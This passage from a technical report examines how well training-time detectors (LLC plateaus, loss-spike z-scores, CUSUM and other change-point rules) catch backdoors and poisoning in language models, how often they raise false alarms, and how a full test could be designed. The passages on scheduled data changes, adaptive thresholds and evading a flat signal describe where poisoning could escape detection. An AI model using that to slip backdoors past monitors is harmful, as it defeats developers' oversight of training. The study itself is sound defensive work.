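Hoogland and colleagues divided the same small model's training run into five stages at the plateaus of its LLC curve, with transitions at about steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. The first four stages appeared in all five random seeds. In three of the seeds, the method split the fifth stage further, but the estimates are noisy that late in training, and the researchers found no significant change in the model during that stage. Their regression transformer, with about 50,000 weights, went through five stages in each of five seeds, and only two of the four boundaries were clear in its loss curve.

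A detector that fired at every boundary would therefore raise at least four false alarms per run. The number of alarms depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and how flat the curve must be to qualify as a plateau. Looking only at the direction of the change would not remove these alarms, because the LLC both rises and falls in clean runs. It fell while the language model's previous-token heads were forming and late in the regression runs.

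Signals that track how training examples affect one another also respond to ordinary learning. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied influence, the effect that giving one example more weight has on the loss on another. They estimate it, much like a susceptibility, from how the two losses vary together across nearby weight settings. If the weights are divided between two solutions, U and V, that variation gains an extra term:

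(share in U) × (share in V) × (difference in loss on example 1) × (difference in loss on example 2)

Each difference is between the average losses under the two solutions. If the differences are 2 and 3 nats, the term is 1.5 when the shares are equal and 0.54 when they are nine to one. Influence can therefore peak in the middle of a transition. In a toy network that learned to separate animals from plants before it separated mammals from birds, training on "dog" at first improved performance on "sparrow" and later worsened it. In language models, influence between certain kinds of token, such as delimiters, changed suddenly at known transitions. The theory gives no reason to expect a bigger peak for a backdoor than for an ordinary skill.

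Some transitions appear only in an unusual signal. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports a transition in the vocabulary of a 3.6-million-weight model trained on Shakespeare, as its output changed from fragments to whole words. The loss curve did not show this transition, just as it did not show the breakthroughs that POLCA uncovered. Hong and Hong's evidence is weak because it comes from one small model.

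*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) reports a clearer case of an unexplained change-point. The index comes from a theory of consciousness and measures how abruptly linguistic information becomes readable from one layer of a network to the next. Rahbar computed it at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M, and a standard change-point method placed a change at step 256, where the average index rose from 39.6 to 66.0. He had predicted a jump at around step 2,000, when induction heads form, so the alarm matched no event on the list. He suggests that the model was consolidating simple word statistics, but he did not test this.

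In Pythia-1.4B, the index swung from values as high as 291 to nearly zero by step 4,000, but the method found no change-point. Rahbar thinks the early extremes are probably fitting artefacts. One alarm in two runs is too little data to estimate an alarm rate, and 11 of the 19 checkpoints came before step 1,000, so the series provides little evidence about later training.

The number of alarms also grows with the number of signals. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a language model on 100 million words for 30,800 iterations and tracked it on 67 grammar tests. Each test has 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and the signal is the gap between the model's perplexity on the two. They dated the change in each gap in two ways.

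Their version of CUSUM subtracts the average gap before each checkpoint from the average after it and picks the checkpoint with the largest difference. Even pure noise has a largest difference, so the method returned a change-point for all 67 tests. Averages of few readings are also noisy, so the largest difference tends to fall near the ends of the run, and about a quarter of the change-points fell at iteration 350. The other method, from the ruptures library, can report no change, but it also returned a change-point for every test. These fell on just five checkpoints, between iterations 3,450 and 9,750.

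The two methods often disagreed widely. For a test of causative verbs, CUSUM placed the change at iteration 30,000 and ruptures placed it at 8,200. Manna and colleagues conclude that much of the model's grammar took shape by about iterations 5,000 to 7,000, which fits the ruptures results better, although they chose CUSUM as their main method. A detector that monitored all 67 gaps separately would raise 67 alarms. With ruptures, merging alarms at the same checkpoint would reduce that to five or fewer.

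These transitions are benign only in that nobody planted them. On 24 of the 67 tests, the model came to prefer the ungrammatical sentences early in training, and by the end it had corrected only one of these preferences.

### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss that usually disappears within a few steps. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an open language model with 70 billion weights, attributes many spikes to high learning rates and to lag in the optimiser. Optimisers such as Adam set the size of each update from running averages of recent gradients. When the gradients change suddenly, the averages lag and the update can be too large.

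The same report gives a formula for flagging a spike:

z = (loss − median of recent losses) / (1.4826 × typical deviation from that median)

The typical deviation is a median, so a few extreme steps barely affect it. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. With a median of 0.88 and a typical deviation of 0.02, a loss of 1.05 gives z = 5.7, above the threshold of 5. Normally distributed noise would cross that threshold about once in 3.5 million steps, so nearly all the spikes in a real run come from something other than ordinary noise.

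The fullest public record of such events is *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open language models. It defines a spike episode as starting at the first step with z above 5 and ending when z stays below 2 for three steps. The table's totals include episodes on the path to the final model and on branches the team discarded by returning to an earlier checkpoint. The two largest models use only about 4 billion and 23 billion of their weights for each token.

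| Weights | Pretraining steps | Spike episodes | Episodes on discarded branches | Rollbacks of more than 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 67 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 226 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 509 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 105 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 33 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion | 450,000 | 376 | 222 | 40 |

The four models in the middle rows trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, adjusted for size, and their loss curves had nearly the same shape. Their spike counts still differed 15-fold, so the false-alarm rate on one clean run is a poor predictor of the rate on another, even when the data are the same.

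Developers can't avoid the problem by ignoring the early part of training. In *K2-V2*, the vast majority of spikes came in the first 40% of the run, as did 91% of those in the smallest K2-Horizon model, whose learning rate fell throughout. But the larger K2-Horizon models kept their learning rate at its peak, and 33% to 57% of their spikes came after the first 40%.

Most loss spikes probably have little lasting effect. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes further pretraining of language models on biological data, reports several spikes that disappeared without intervention. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had essentially the same loss on held-out data. The paper suggests that the spikes came from occasional batches with large gradients in a very mixed dataset. A detector that reads only saved checkpoints would miss most such spikes, while one that reads the loss at every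 step would flag them.

Wide spikes are more serious than narrow ones, and the K2 Team found that they sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks. Its monitor therefore restores an earlier checkpoint only if the loss stays high. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the loss had to exceed 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and 1.2 in at least one of them. This alarm rule is already used in large training runs, and it avoids many false alarms by ignoring narrow spikes. But its thresholds are fixed loss values, so the team has to reset them whenever the normal loss changes.

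The gradient norm also gives little early warning of spikes. In the K2-Horizon runs, it helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it. Even without spikes, the gradient norm in *K2-V2* drifted upwards until about halfway through the run and then fell, so a detector with a fixed threshold could fire on the drift alone.

The log records when a spike happened. If it also records the data order, a developer can examine the batch that caused the spike. But an unusual poisoned document could also cause a spike, so a logged spike does not show that the batch was benign.

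### Restarts and rollbacks

At the scale of the K2-Horizon runs, the K2 Team expects hardware to fail and treats automatic restarts as routine. The software saves a checkpoint about every 250 steps and relaunches the run from the most recent valid one. A restart that also restores the optimiser's running averages should barely disturb any signal, apart from repeating the steps since that checkpoint.

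The deepest rollback, in the 7-billion-weight model, discarded 22,124 steps, or 2% of the run. A detector running alongside training would register the weights, activations and LLC jumping back to their earlier values, and the log would fully explain the resulting alarm. *K2-Horizon* counts rollbacks by how far the run went back, whatever triggered them, so the table does not separate hardware faults from loss spikes.

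The released checkpoints include none of the discarded branches, so a detector applied to them later could be tested on at most 154 of the largest model's 376 spikes. An experimenter who plants an event also has to check that a later rollback did not remove it. For example, the effect of Souly and colleagues' ten poisoned batches would disappear if the run returned to a checkpoint saved before them.

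### Scheduled changes and new stages

The team training the largest K2-Horizon model changed its data mixture after 210,000 steps. The new mixture had more web text and replaced some of the source code with worked reasoning about code. The team also discarded the optimiser's running averages and raised the learning rate from nearly zero back to its peak over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the change and 1.10 over the first 100 after it. By step 50,000 of the new phase it had fallen to 1.01, so ten steps in a row above 0.97 would have been normal by then.

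The log shows exactly when this jump happened, but not how much each of the three changes contributed to it. A backdoor introduced at the same point could go unnoticed for the same reason. A new data mixture brings in new text, some of which may be poisoned, and the developer has a ready explanation for any alarm it triggers. An evaluator who discards every alarm near a scheduled change will get fewer false alarms, but will also miss events planted at those points.

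Changes in batch size and learning rate affect the detectors' signals even when the data stay the same. The smallest K2-Horizon model used 8.4 million tokens per batch in pretraining, then 5.2 million and 4.2 million in the next two stages. Halving the batch makes random variation in the loss and the gradient about 1.4 times as large, which could push either past a threshold set earlier. Cutting the learning rate shrinks the weight changes, which caused false alarms in the trigger-naming detector.

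Other scheduled changes alter the model without any training. After pretraining, the K2 Team averaged the last four saved checkpoints of its largest model and continued from the average. No training step had produced the averaged weights, so an auditor who replayed single steps would find a mismatch there. The team also increased a constant in the model's encoding of word positions from 500,000 to 1 million, and later to 10 million. This change makes the same weights give different activations, so comparing representations would probably show a shift before the next update.

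These changes were part of mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the team extended the model's context from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five copies of the model separately, in areas such as search and tool use, before merging their weights and fine-tuning the result. The recipe for the largest model includes nine planned changes after the start of pretraining: the second data mixture, four mid-training stages, reinforcement learning, the merger and two phases of fine-tuning. The smallest model has ten by a similar count.

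Switching to reinforcement learning disturbs almost every signal. Reward replaces next-token loss as the training objective, so the old loss curve ends and the LLC describes a different landscape. In a detector test, this counts as an objective change that the developers announced. An unannounced change could produce the same signals, and developers could tell the two apart only by checking the log.

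Planned stages can also cause unexpected problems. When the team trained a late checkpoint of its smallest model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, the model's outputs lost much of their variety. The team then alternated mathematics and coding. Long training on extended tasks also made its small models prone to repeating themselves in loops, and the team had to add another stage to correct this. A log would list the stages, but someone would still have to test the model to discover the looping.

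### Public checkpoint suites

Researchers who need control runs can download checkpoints from open training runs instead of training their own models. Pythia offers 154 checkpoints for each model, saved at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps to step 143,000. Only one checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls inside the window where induction heads would be expected to form. A backdoor that took hold over ten batches late in the run would fall between two checkpoints.

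The suite's original release has one run for each combination of model size and data version. An extension called PolyPythias (2025) added nine random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, which gives ten runs per size. A researcher who gets an alarm on a larger model can rarely check whether it recurs with another seed.

*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* found no public loss logs for the two smallest models it examined, and the logs it found for some others were joined from several runs. For Pythia-410M, the join is at step 35,000, where the overlapping losses differ by up to 0.019, so a kink detector with a sensitive threshold might fire there.

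K2-Horizon has better logs but fewer runs. Its 58 logged training runs are stages and side branches of only six models, each of a different size. The release contains 380 checkpoints, 36 to 70 per model. The 70 for the 7-billion-weight model cover 1.1 million pretraining steps and all the later stages, so they average more than 15,000 steps apart.

No one is known to have planted a backdoor in these public runs, but their data come largely from the web and could contain poisoned examples. Researchers can therefore use the runs to count how often a detector fires on ordinary training, but not to prove that each alarm was false.

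### Alarms per run

The published counts come from different signals and models, so they cannot be combined into a single rate. The table treats every change as an alarm.

| Signal and rule | Runs | Alarms per run |
|---|---|---|
| Plateaus in the LLC, small language model (Hoogland and colleagues) | 5 | At least 4, more in three runs |
| Plateaus in the LLC, regression model (Hoogland and colleagues) | 5 | 4 |
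| Change-points in the Ignition Index (Rahbar) | 2 | 1 and 0 |
| CUSUM on 67 grammar tests (Manna and colleagues) | 1 | 67 |
| Loss spikes with z above 5 (*K2-Horizon*) | 6 | 33 to 509 |

Based on the evidence, a detector that fires on every loss spike would raise tens to hundreds of false alarms in a large pretraining run. The median for the six K2-Horizon models is about 165 spikes. The largest model had about one spike for every 2,900 steps of its final path. Scheduled changes could add about ten more alarms over the model's whole development. A developer could remove most of these alarms by ignoring narrow spikes and checking the log for scheduled changes, but might then miss a backdoor that arrived with a scheduled change.

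The remaining alarms would come from learned structure, which causes at least four per run in small transformers. No comparable alarm rate exists for large models, because nobody has a full list of what they learn and when. These counts also don't give an alarm rate for the LLC, activations or weight changes over a full large-scale pretraining run, or for any signal during reinforcement learning.

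## Setting an alarm and counting its errors

In the counts of benign transitions, every change in a signal is an alarm. A developer would want a rule that fires only on large or lasting changes. Statisticians have designed such rules since the 1950s, at first for quality control, where a process that works properly gives a stable output. A healthy training run is not stable, so the textbook error rates of these rules do not apply to it directly.

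### Change-point rules

The CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum) adds up small deviations until their total is too large to ignore. According to van den Burg and Williams (2020), in *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, Page introduced it in 1954. The rule is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

Here x_t is the latest reading of the signal, μ is its normal value, k is a slack term that absorbs ordinary noise, and h is the threshold. The sum starts at zero. Suppose μ is 10, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, k is 0.5 and h is 4. The developer takes a reading every 1,000 steps, and something raises the signal just after step 60,000.

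| Step | Reading | Reading − μ − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57,000 | 10.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 58,000 | 9.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 59,000 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 60,000 | 10.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 61,000 | 11.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 62,000 | 11.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 63,000 | 11.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| 64,000 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

The alarm comes at step 64,000, after a delay of 4,000 steps. No reading was more than 2.3 standard deviations above normal, so a rule that needed a single reading three standard deviations above normal would have missed the change. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long quiet stretch does not build up a deficit that a later rise would have to cancel.

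A lasting rise of size δ takes roughly h / (δ − k) readings to set off the alarm. If δ is smaller than k, the sum tends to fall back to zero, so CUSUM will usually miss the change. Raising h reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. With independent, normally distributed noise, the settings in the example give a false alarm about once every 340 readings, so about one clean run in four would have one within 100 readings. Raising h to 5 would lower that to about one in ten. The rule as written catches only rises. Adding a second sum to catch falls would roughly double the false alarms.

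Three other methods differ from CUSUM as follows:

- EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) raises an alarm when a running average, made for example of 20% of the newest reading and 80% of the previous average, leaves a fixed band.
- Page–Hinkley keeps a running total of deviations and raises an alarm when the total has moved far enough from its earlier lowest or highest value. With a fixed μ, its test for rises is CUSUM in another form, but common versions replace μ with the average of all readings so far.
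- PELT (pruned exact linear time) divides a finished series into segments so that the readings within each are as alike as possible, and charges a penalty for each extra segment.

CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley can run during training, but PELT and the version of CUSUM that Manna and colleagues used need the whole run first. A developer could rerun PELT after every new reading, but each rerun would add another chance of a false alarm, so the developer would have to measure the false-alarm rate again.

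No alarm rule can make up for a signal that the event does not change. Song (2026) proves this for independent observations in the review *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*. If the readings have the same distribution before and after the change, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5% will catch the change at most 5% of the time. A signal computed only on text that the backdoor does not affect would have this problem.

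### Where the threshold comes from

A common way to set a threshold without clean runs is to shuffle the readings many times and check how often a shuffled series scores as high as the real one. Song points out that this works only if every order of the readings is equally likely when nothing has changed. Loss falls over the course of a healthy run, so this method would flag a change in almost every clean run. The threshold therefore has to come from other clean runs.

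A simple way to set the threshold is to run the detector on n clean runs and use the highest score from any of them. If the next clean run resembles these, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm in the new run is 1/(n + 1).

| Clean runs used for the threshold | Chance of a false alarm in a new clean run |
|---|---|
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 17% |
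| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

Kakati set each threshold from only four control runs, and it is not known how much the extra 10% margin makes up for this. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), which tests monitors that predict when a robot is about to fail, also had too few calibration runs on real robots to set a 10% threshold. It had five, and so reported no false-alarm rate for the real robots.

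Estimating the false-alarm rate also takes more clean runs than most studies have. After its correction for the size of the weight change, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports no false alarms in six clean models. By this report's calculation, that result leaves a 95% upper bound of about 39% on the false-alarm rate, the value of p at which (1 − p)^6, the probability of no alarms in six independent clean runs, falls to 5%. Even this bound is optimistic, because the correction was a response to false alarms in the same six models. Bringing the bound below 5% would take 59 clean runs with no false alarms, and bringing it below 1% would take 299.

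Confirming a small error rate takes many runs, even in simulation. *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) uses 8,000 simulated monitoring streams to check a false-alarm rate of 0.1% at each moment, which gives only about eight false alarms at any one moment. Training a large language model that many times is not feasible.

Letting the threshold adjust to recent readings of the run under test could reduce the need for clean runs, but it can also make the monitor miss failures. In the robot experiments, when the threshold updated after every episode, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.5%, but the monitor flagged only 29% of the failing episodes. When it updated only after successful episodes, the false-alarm rate was 8.2% and the monitor flagged 94% of the failing episodes. During training, nobody knows which stretches are clean, so poisoned data added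 slowly could raise the threshold and go undetected.

### When an alarm counts as a hit

In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) trained two cooperating agents for 40,000 episodes and planted an objective change at episode 20,000. One agent saw the colour of the goal and sent a message, which the other used to move to the right landmark. After the change, the reward's target was the landmark farthest from the original goal. They also trained matched runs without the change. All the alarm rules used the same statistical test and settings to compare the last ten values of a signal with earlier ones. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

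| Signal | Delay in episodes | Alarms before the change | Further alarms after the first hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in each episode | 18,424 (detected in one run of three) | 0 | 0 |
| Reward averaged over eight episodes | 104 | 298 | 286 |
| Recent variability of that average | 251 | 11 | 11 |

The averaged reward had the shortest delay, but that is no evidence that it detected the reward change. It raised 298 alarms in 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67 episodes, so an unrelated rule that fired equally often would have raised an alarm about as soon after the change. When the experimenters changed the landmark colours instead, the averaged reward had a delay of 52 episodes, which is also about what chance would give.

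The variability signal does better on this comparison. Before the change, it raised an alarm about once every 1,900 episodes. If those alarms were spread evenly, an average delay as short as 251 episodes over three runs would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, so the signal probably responded to the new reward. But every run had several false alarms before the change, so a developer who investigated the first alarm would have found nothing.

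Averaging probably caused most of the false alarms. The test's nominal error rate of 0.02% would give about four false alarms in 20,000 episodes. That rate applies to independent readings, but successive eight-episode averages share seven episodes. Smoothing an LLC curve or a loss curve before looking for changes would create the same problem, and a textbook threshold would be far too low.

The width of the window in which an alarm counts as a hit can change a score several-fold. *Hunter* (2023), which describes a tool for finding slowdowns in software, reports F1 scores for different margins of error around the true change. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of events caught) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The tool's F1 was 0.15 with a margin of one second and 0.61 with a margin of four seconds. PELT scored zero until the margin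 reached three seconds. Van den Burg and Williams count only one alarm as a hit for each event, since otherwise a detector that fired five times around one event would score five hits.

### What counts as one error

A detector can have a low error rate per reading and still raise many false alarms per run. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the electric current drawn by AI chips to detect hidden training on chips declared for other work. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the short windows in which the chips were only generating text. When it ran continuously over a separate test day, it started no false alarms during such work. The paper therefore reports both the number of false alarms per hour and the share of time the monitor spent in alarm, since one long false alarm takes one investigation, while 50 short ones might take 50.

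The number of tests grows quickly when a developer monitors each component. The Pythia-1B study covered 144 components at 154 checkpoints, or 153 steps between checkpoints. By this report's calculation, testing every component at every step would take 22,032 tests, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per test, a clean run would produce about 22 false alarms on average. That average holds even if the tests are not independent. If they were independent, a clean run would almost certainly produce at least one false alarm.

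Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, would fix this. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for the whole run, each test could have an error rate of only about 0.0002%, which would make small events harder to detect. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), a study of monitors for deployed models, several detectors raised alarms on more than one of 30 days when the data had not changed. The correction removed most of these false alarms but also made the detectors less sensitive.

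Song notes that the correction is stricter than necessary when tests overlap, because it ignores the overlap. The alternative is to repeat the full search on data with no change. For a training detector, that means taking the highest score over all components and checkpoints in each clean run and setting the threshold from those maxima. The maxima will reflect any tendency of neighbouring components to spike together. Hughes and colleagues did something similar when they searched for triggers. They tried about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens along with the planted one, and counted the planted trigger as found only if it scored above the level the others reached.

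Choosing the best signal after seeing the results is another search, so Kakati's best counts were probably partly luck. *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* (2026) scored 12 methods with default settings and again with the best settings an exhaustive search could find, and reported the second set separately as "Oracle" results. An Oracle score shows how well a method could do if someone already knew where the changes were. Someone monitoring a new run should expect a score closer to the default one, unless settings tuned on other runs also work on it.

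### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector can be wrong in most of its alarms if planted events are rare. Suppose that one transition in 1,000 is planted, and that a detector catches 90% of planted transitions and fires on 1% of benign ones. Among 100,000 transitions, it catches 90 of the 100 planted ones and fires on 999 of the 99,900 benign ones, so 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, as nobody knows the real one. If the rate were one in a million, about one alarm in 11,000 would be correct.

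If every alarm stopped the run, there would be about 11 needless stops for each justified one. Stopping automatically would make sense only if missing a planted event did more than 11 times as much harm as a needless stop. That may be true of a short fine-tuning run on untrusted data, where a stop loses an hour, but it is much harder to argue for a pretraining run that occupies a large cluster for months. For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%, and confirming that rate would take more than 3,000 benign transitions with no alarms.

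The same detector is much more useful if an alarm only triggers a closer check. The developer would then check 1,089 transitions instead of 100,000, about 92 times fewer, but would miss 10 planted events that checking everything might have caught. If the check also catches 90% of planted events and wrongly flags 1% of benign ones, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's, it would flag 81 planted events and about 10 benign transitions, so 89% of its alarms would be correct.

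That figure depends heavily on the detector and the check making unrelated mistakes. If the detector looks for a kink in the loss and the check looks for a jump in the LLC, both may respond to the same ordinary transition, and the second alarm adds little. A better check would look for something that a benign transition doesn't have, such as a trigger. The trigger-naming statistic in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* is a candidate because it produces a token that the developer can test on the model. It has only been tried on small models.

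Some responses to an alarm, such as looking up the training log, take so little effort that a developer could automate them. Saving an extra checkpoint uses only storage and lets someone return to that point in training later.

An alarm is unnecessary if a closer check takes little enough compute and labor to run at every checkpoint. A developer who can test a model's refusals every 1,000 steps does not need a signal to decide when to test them. Developmental detectors are therefore most useful for triggering checks that take too much compute or labor to run at every checkpoint, such as a search for unknown triggers or a review by an expert.

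Which detector is better also depends on what the alarm is used for. F1 can favor the wrong one because it treats a missed event and a false alarm as equally bad, which *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis* lists as a weakness of its own scores. Suppose a stricter threshold catches only 50% of planted events but fires on only 0.05% of benign transitions. Half of its alarms would be right, and its F1 would be 0.50, compared with 0.15 for the detector that catches 90%. The stricter threshold is better if an alarm stops the run. If an alarm only starts a quick check, the stricter threshold is worse, because it would miss 40 more of every 100 planted events to save about 1,000 checks.

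The absence of an alarm is also somewhat reassuring. In the example, it lowers the chance that a transition was planted from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. But this relies on the 90% detection rate, so a developer who skipped other checks because no alarm had fired would be relying on the detector most for the kinds of events nobody has tested it on.

### Mistakes in tests of backdoor defences

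Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for systematization of knowledge), reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and re-tested 15 of the defences on image classifiers. They found these problems:

- Over 73% of the defences had been tried on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images.
- Only about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defence and tries to get around it.
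- Most papers did not discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor.
- Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.
- Most papers chose the defence's settings by experiment and gave no clear way to choose them in a new situation.

The re-tests suggest that these omissions matter. Several defences that did well on MNIST failed on ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million images, where only one removed backdoors reliably without ruining the classifier. Across ten runs of the same experiment, attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. Some defences also made clean classifiers noticeably less accurate. Abad and colleagues kept each defence's default settings, which they admit probably made several look worse than they could be, and they studied only images. Still, a training-time detector's hit rate would have most of the same weaknesses if it came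 from one small model, one recipe and one seed.

### A full test

The 3-million-weight language model that Hoogland and colleagues studied would suit a first full test. The test could use three recipes that differ in learning-rate schedule, batch size and data mixture:

| Type of run | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, two recipes | 40 | Set the threshold |
| Clean, all three recipes | 60 | Count false alarms |
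| Planted, all three recipes | 60 | Count misses and measure delays |
| Sham, all three recipes | 60 | Count alarms on harmless new data or rewards |

Each planted run would branch off from one of the 60 clean test runs at a step chosen at random between 40% and 80% of the way through, and a sham run would branch off at the same step. The clean, planted and sham runs would share the same history up to that step, so the experimenter should count any alarm before it only once.

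The 60 planted events could cover four kinds, with 15 runs each: a backdoor from concentrated poison, a backdoor from thinly scattered poison, training on narrow harmful material, and a change of objective. The experimenter could use two kinds to choose signals and settings, then test on the other two only once. TRACE's failure on backdoors shows why tuning has to exclude entire kinds of event. Leaving the third recipe out when setting the threshold would show whether the threshold still works on a different recipe.

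If the detector raised no false alarms in the 60 clean test runs, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate would be about 5%. For just the 20 runs with the unfamiliar recipe, the bound would be 14%. If it caught all 30 events of the unfamiliar kinds, its miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%. So a test of this size could separate a good detector from a poor one but could not establish the very low error rates that an automatic stop would need.

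Before seeing any test results, the experimenter should write down:

- the settings of every signal and the alarm rule,
- how long after an event an alarm still counts, and from which date the delay runs,
- the attack success rate below which a planted backdoor counts as having failed to form, and how to score such runs,
- which result would mean that the detector does not work.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* came close to this. The experimenter fixed the method before building the test triggers and wrote down what each possible outcome would mean before displaying the results. Several of the paper's negative findings came from tests set up this way. The robot study labels every analysis outside its plan as exploratory, so readers can give those analyses less weight.

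Blind scoring would prevent the experimenter from accepting a doubtful alarm more readily because the run is known to contain a planted change. A colleague would give the runs random numbers and keep the key. The scorer would get the signals and the log that an ordinary developer would have, including restarts and scheduled changes, but not the record of what was planted. Code fixed in advance would produce the list of alarms before anyone opened the key.

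Every signal should also get the same amount of tuning, as Abad and colleagues recommend. The LLC has many more settings than the loss, and if an experimenter tried 50 versions of the LLC and only one of the loss, the extra tuning could account for some of the difference in results. After the blind scoring, someone who knows the detector should try to plant events that keep its signal flat. Those results need a separate score because they measure how hard the detector is to evade, not how often it catches events that weren't designed to evade it.

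The computation needed depends mostly on the signal. Because planted and sham runs reuse the first part of a clean run, the 220 runs take about as much training as 148 complete ones. Loss and gradient signals add almost no computation. If each LLC estimate takes 32,000 gradient computations, 100 estimates in a run of 100,000 steps would take 32 times as much computation as the training. The whole test would then take about as much as 4,900 training runs, unless the experimenter accepted shorter chains and noisier estimates.

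Failed attempts add to the computing time. In the re-tests by Abad and colleagues, the 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, which was only about 78% of the total they used. An experimenter with limited computing time could start with the 40 threshold runs and the backdoors from concentrated poison, which should be the easiest events to detect. If a signal misses most of those, there is little reason to run the rest of the test on it.
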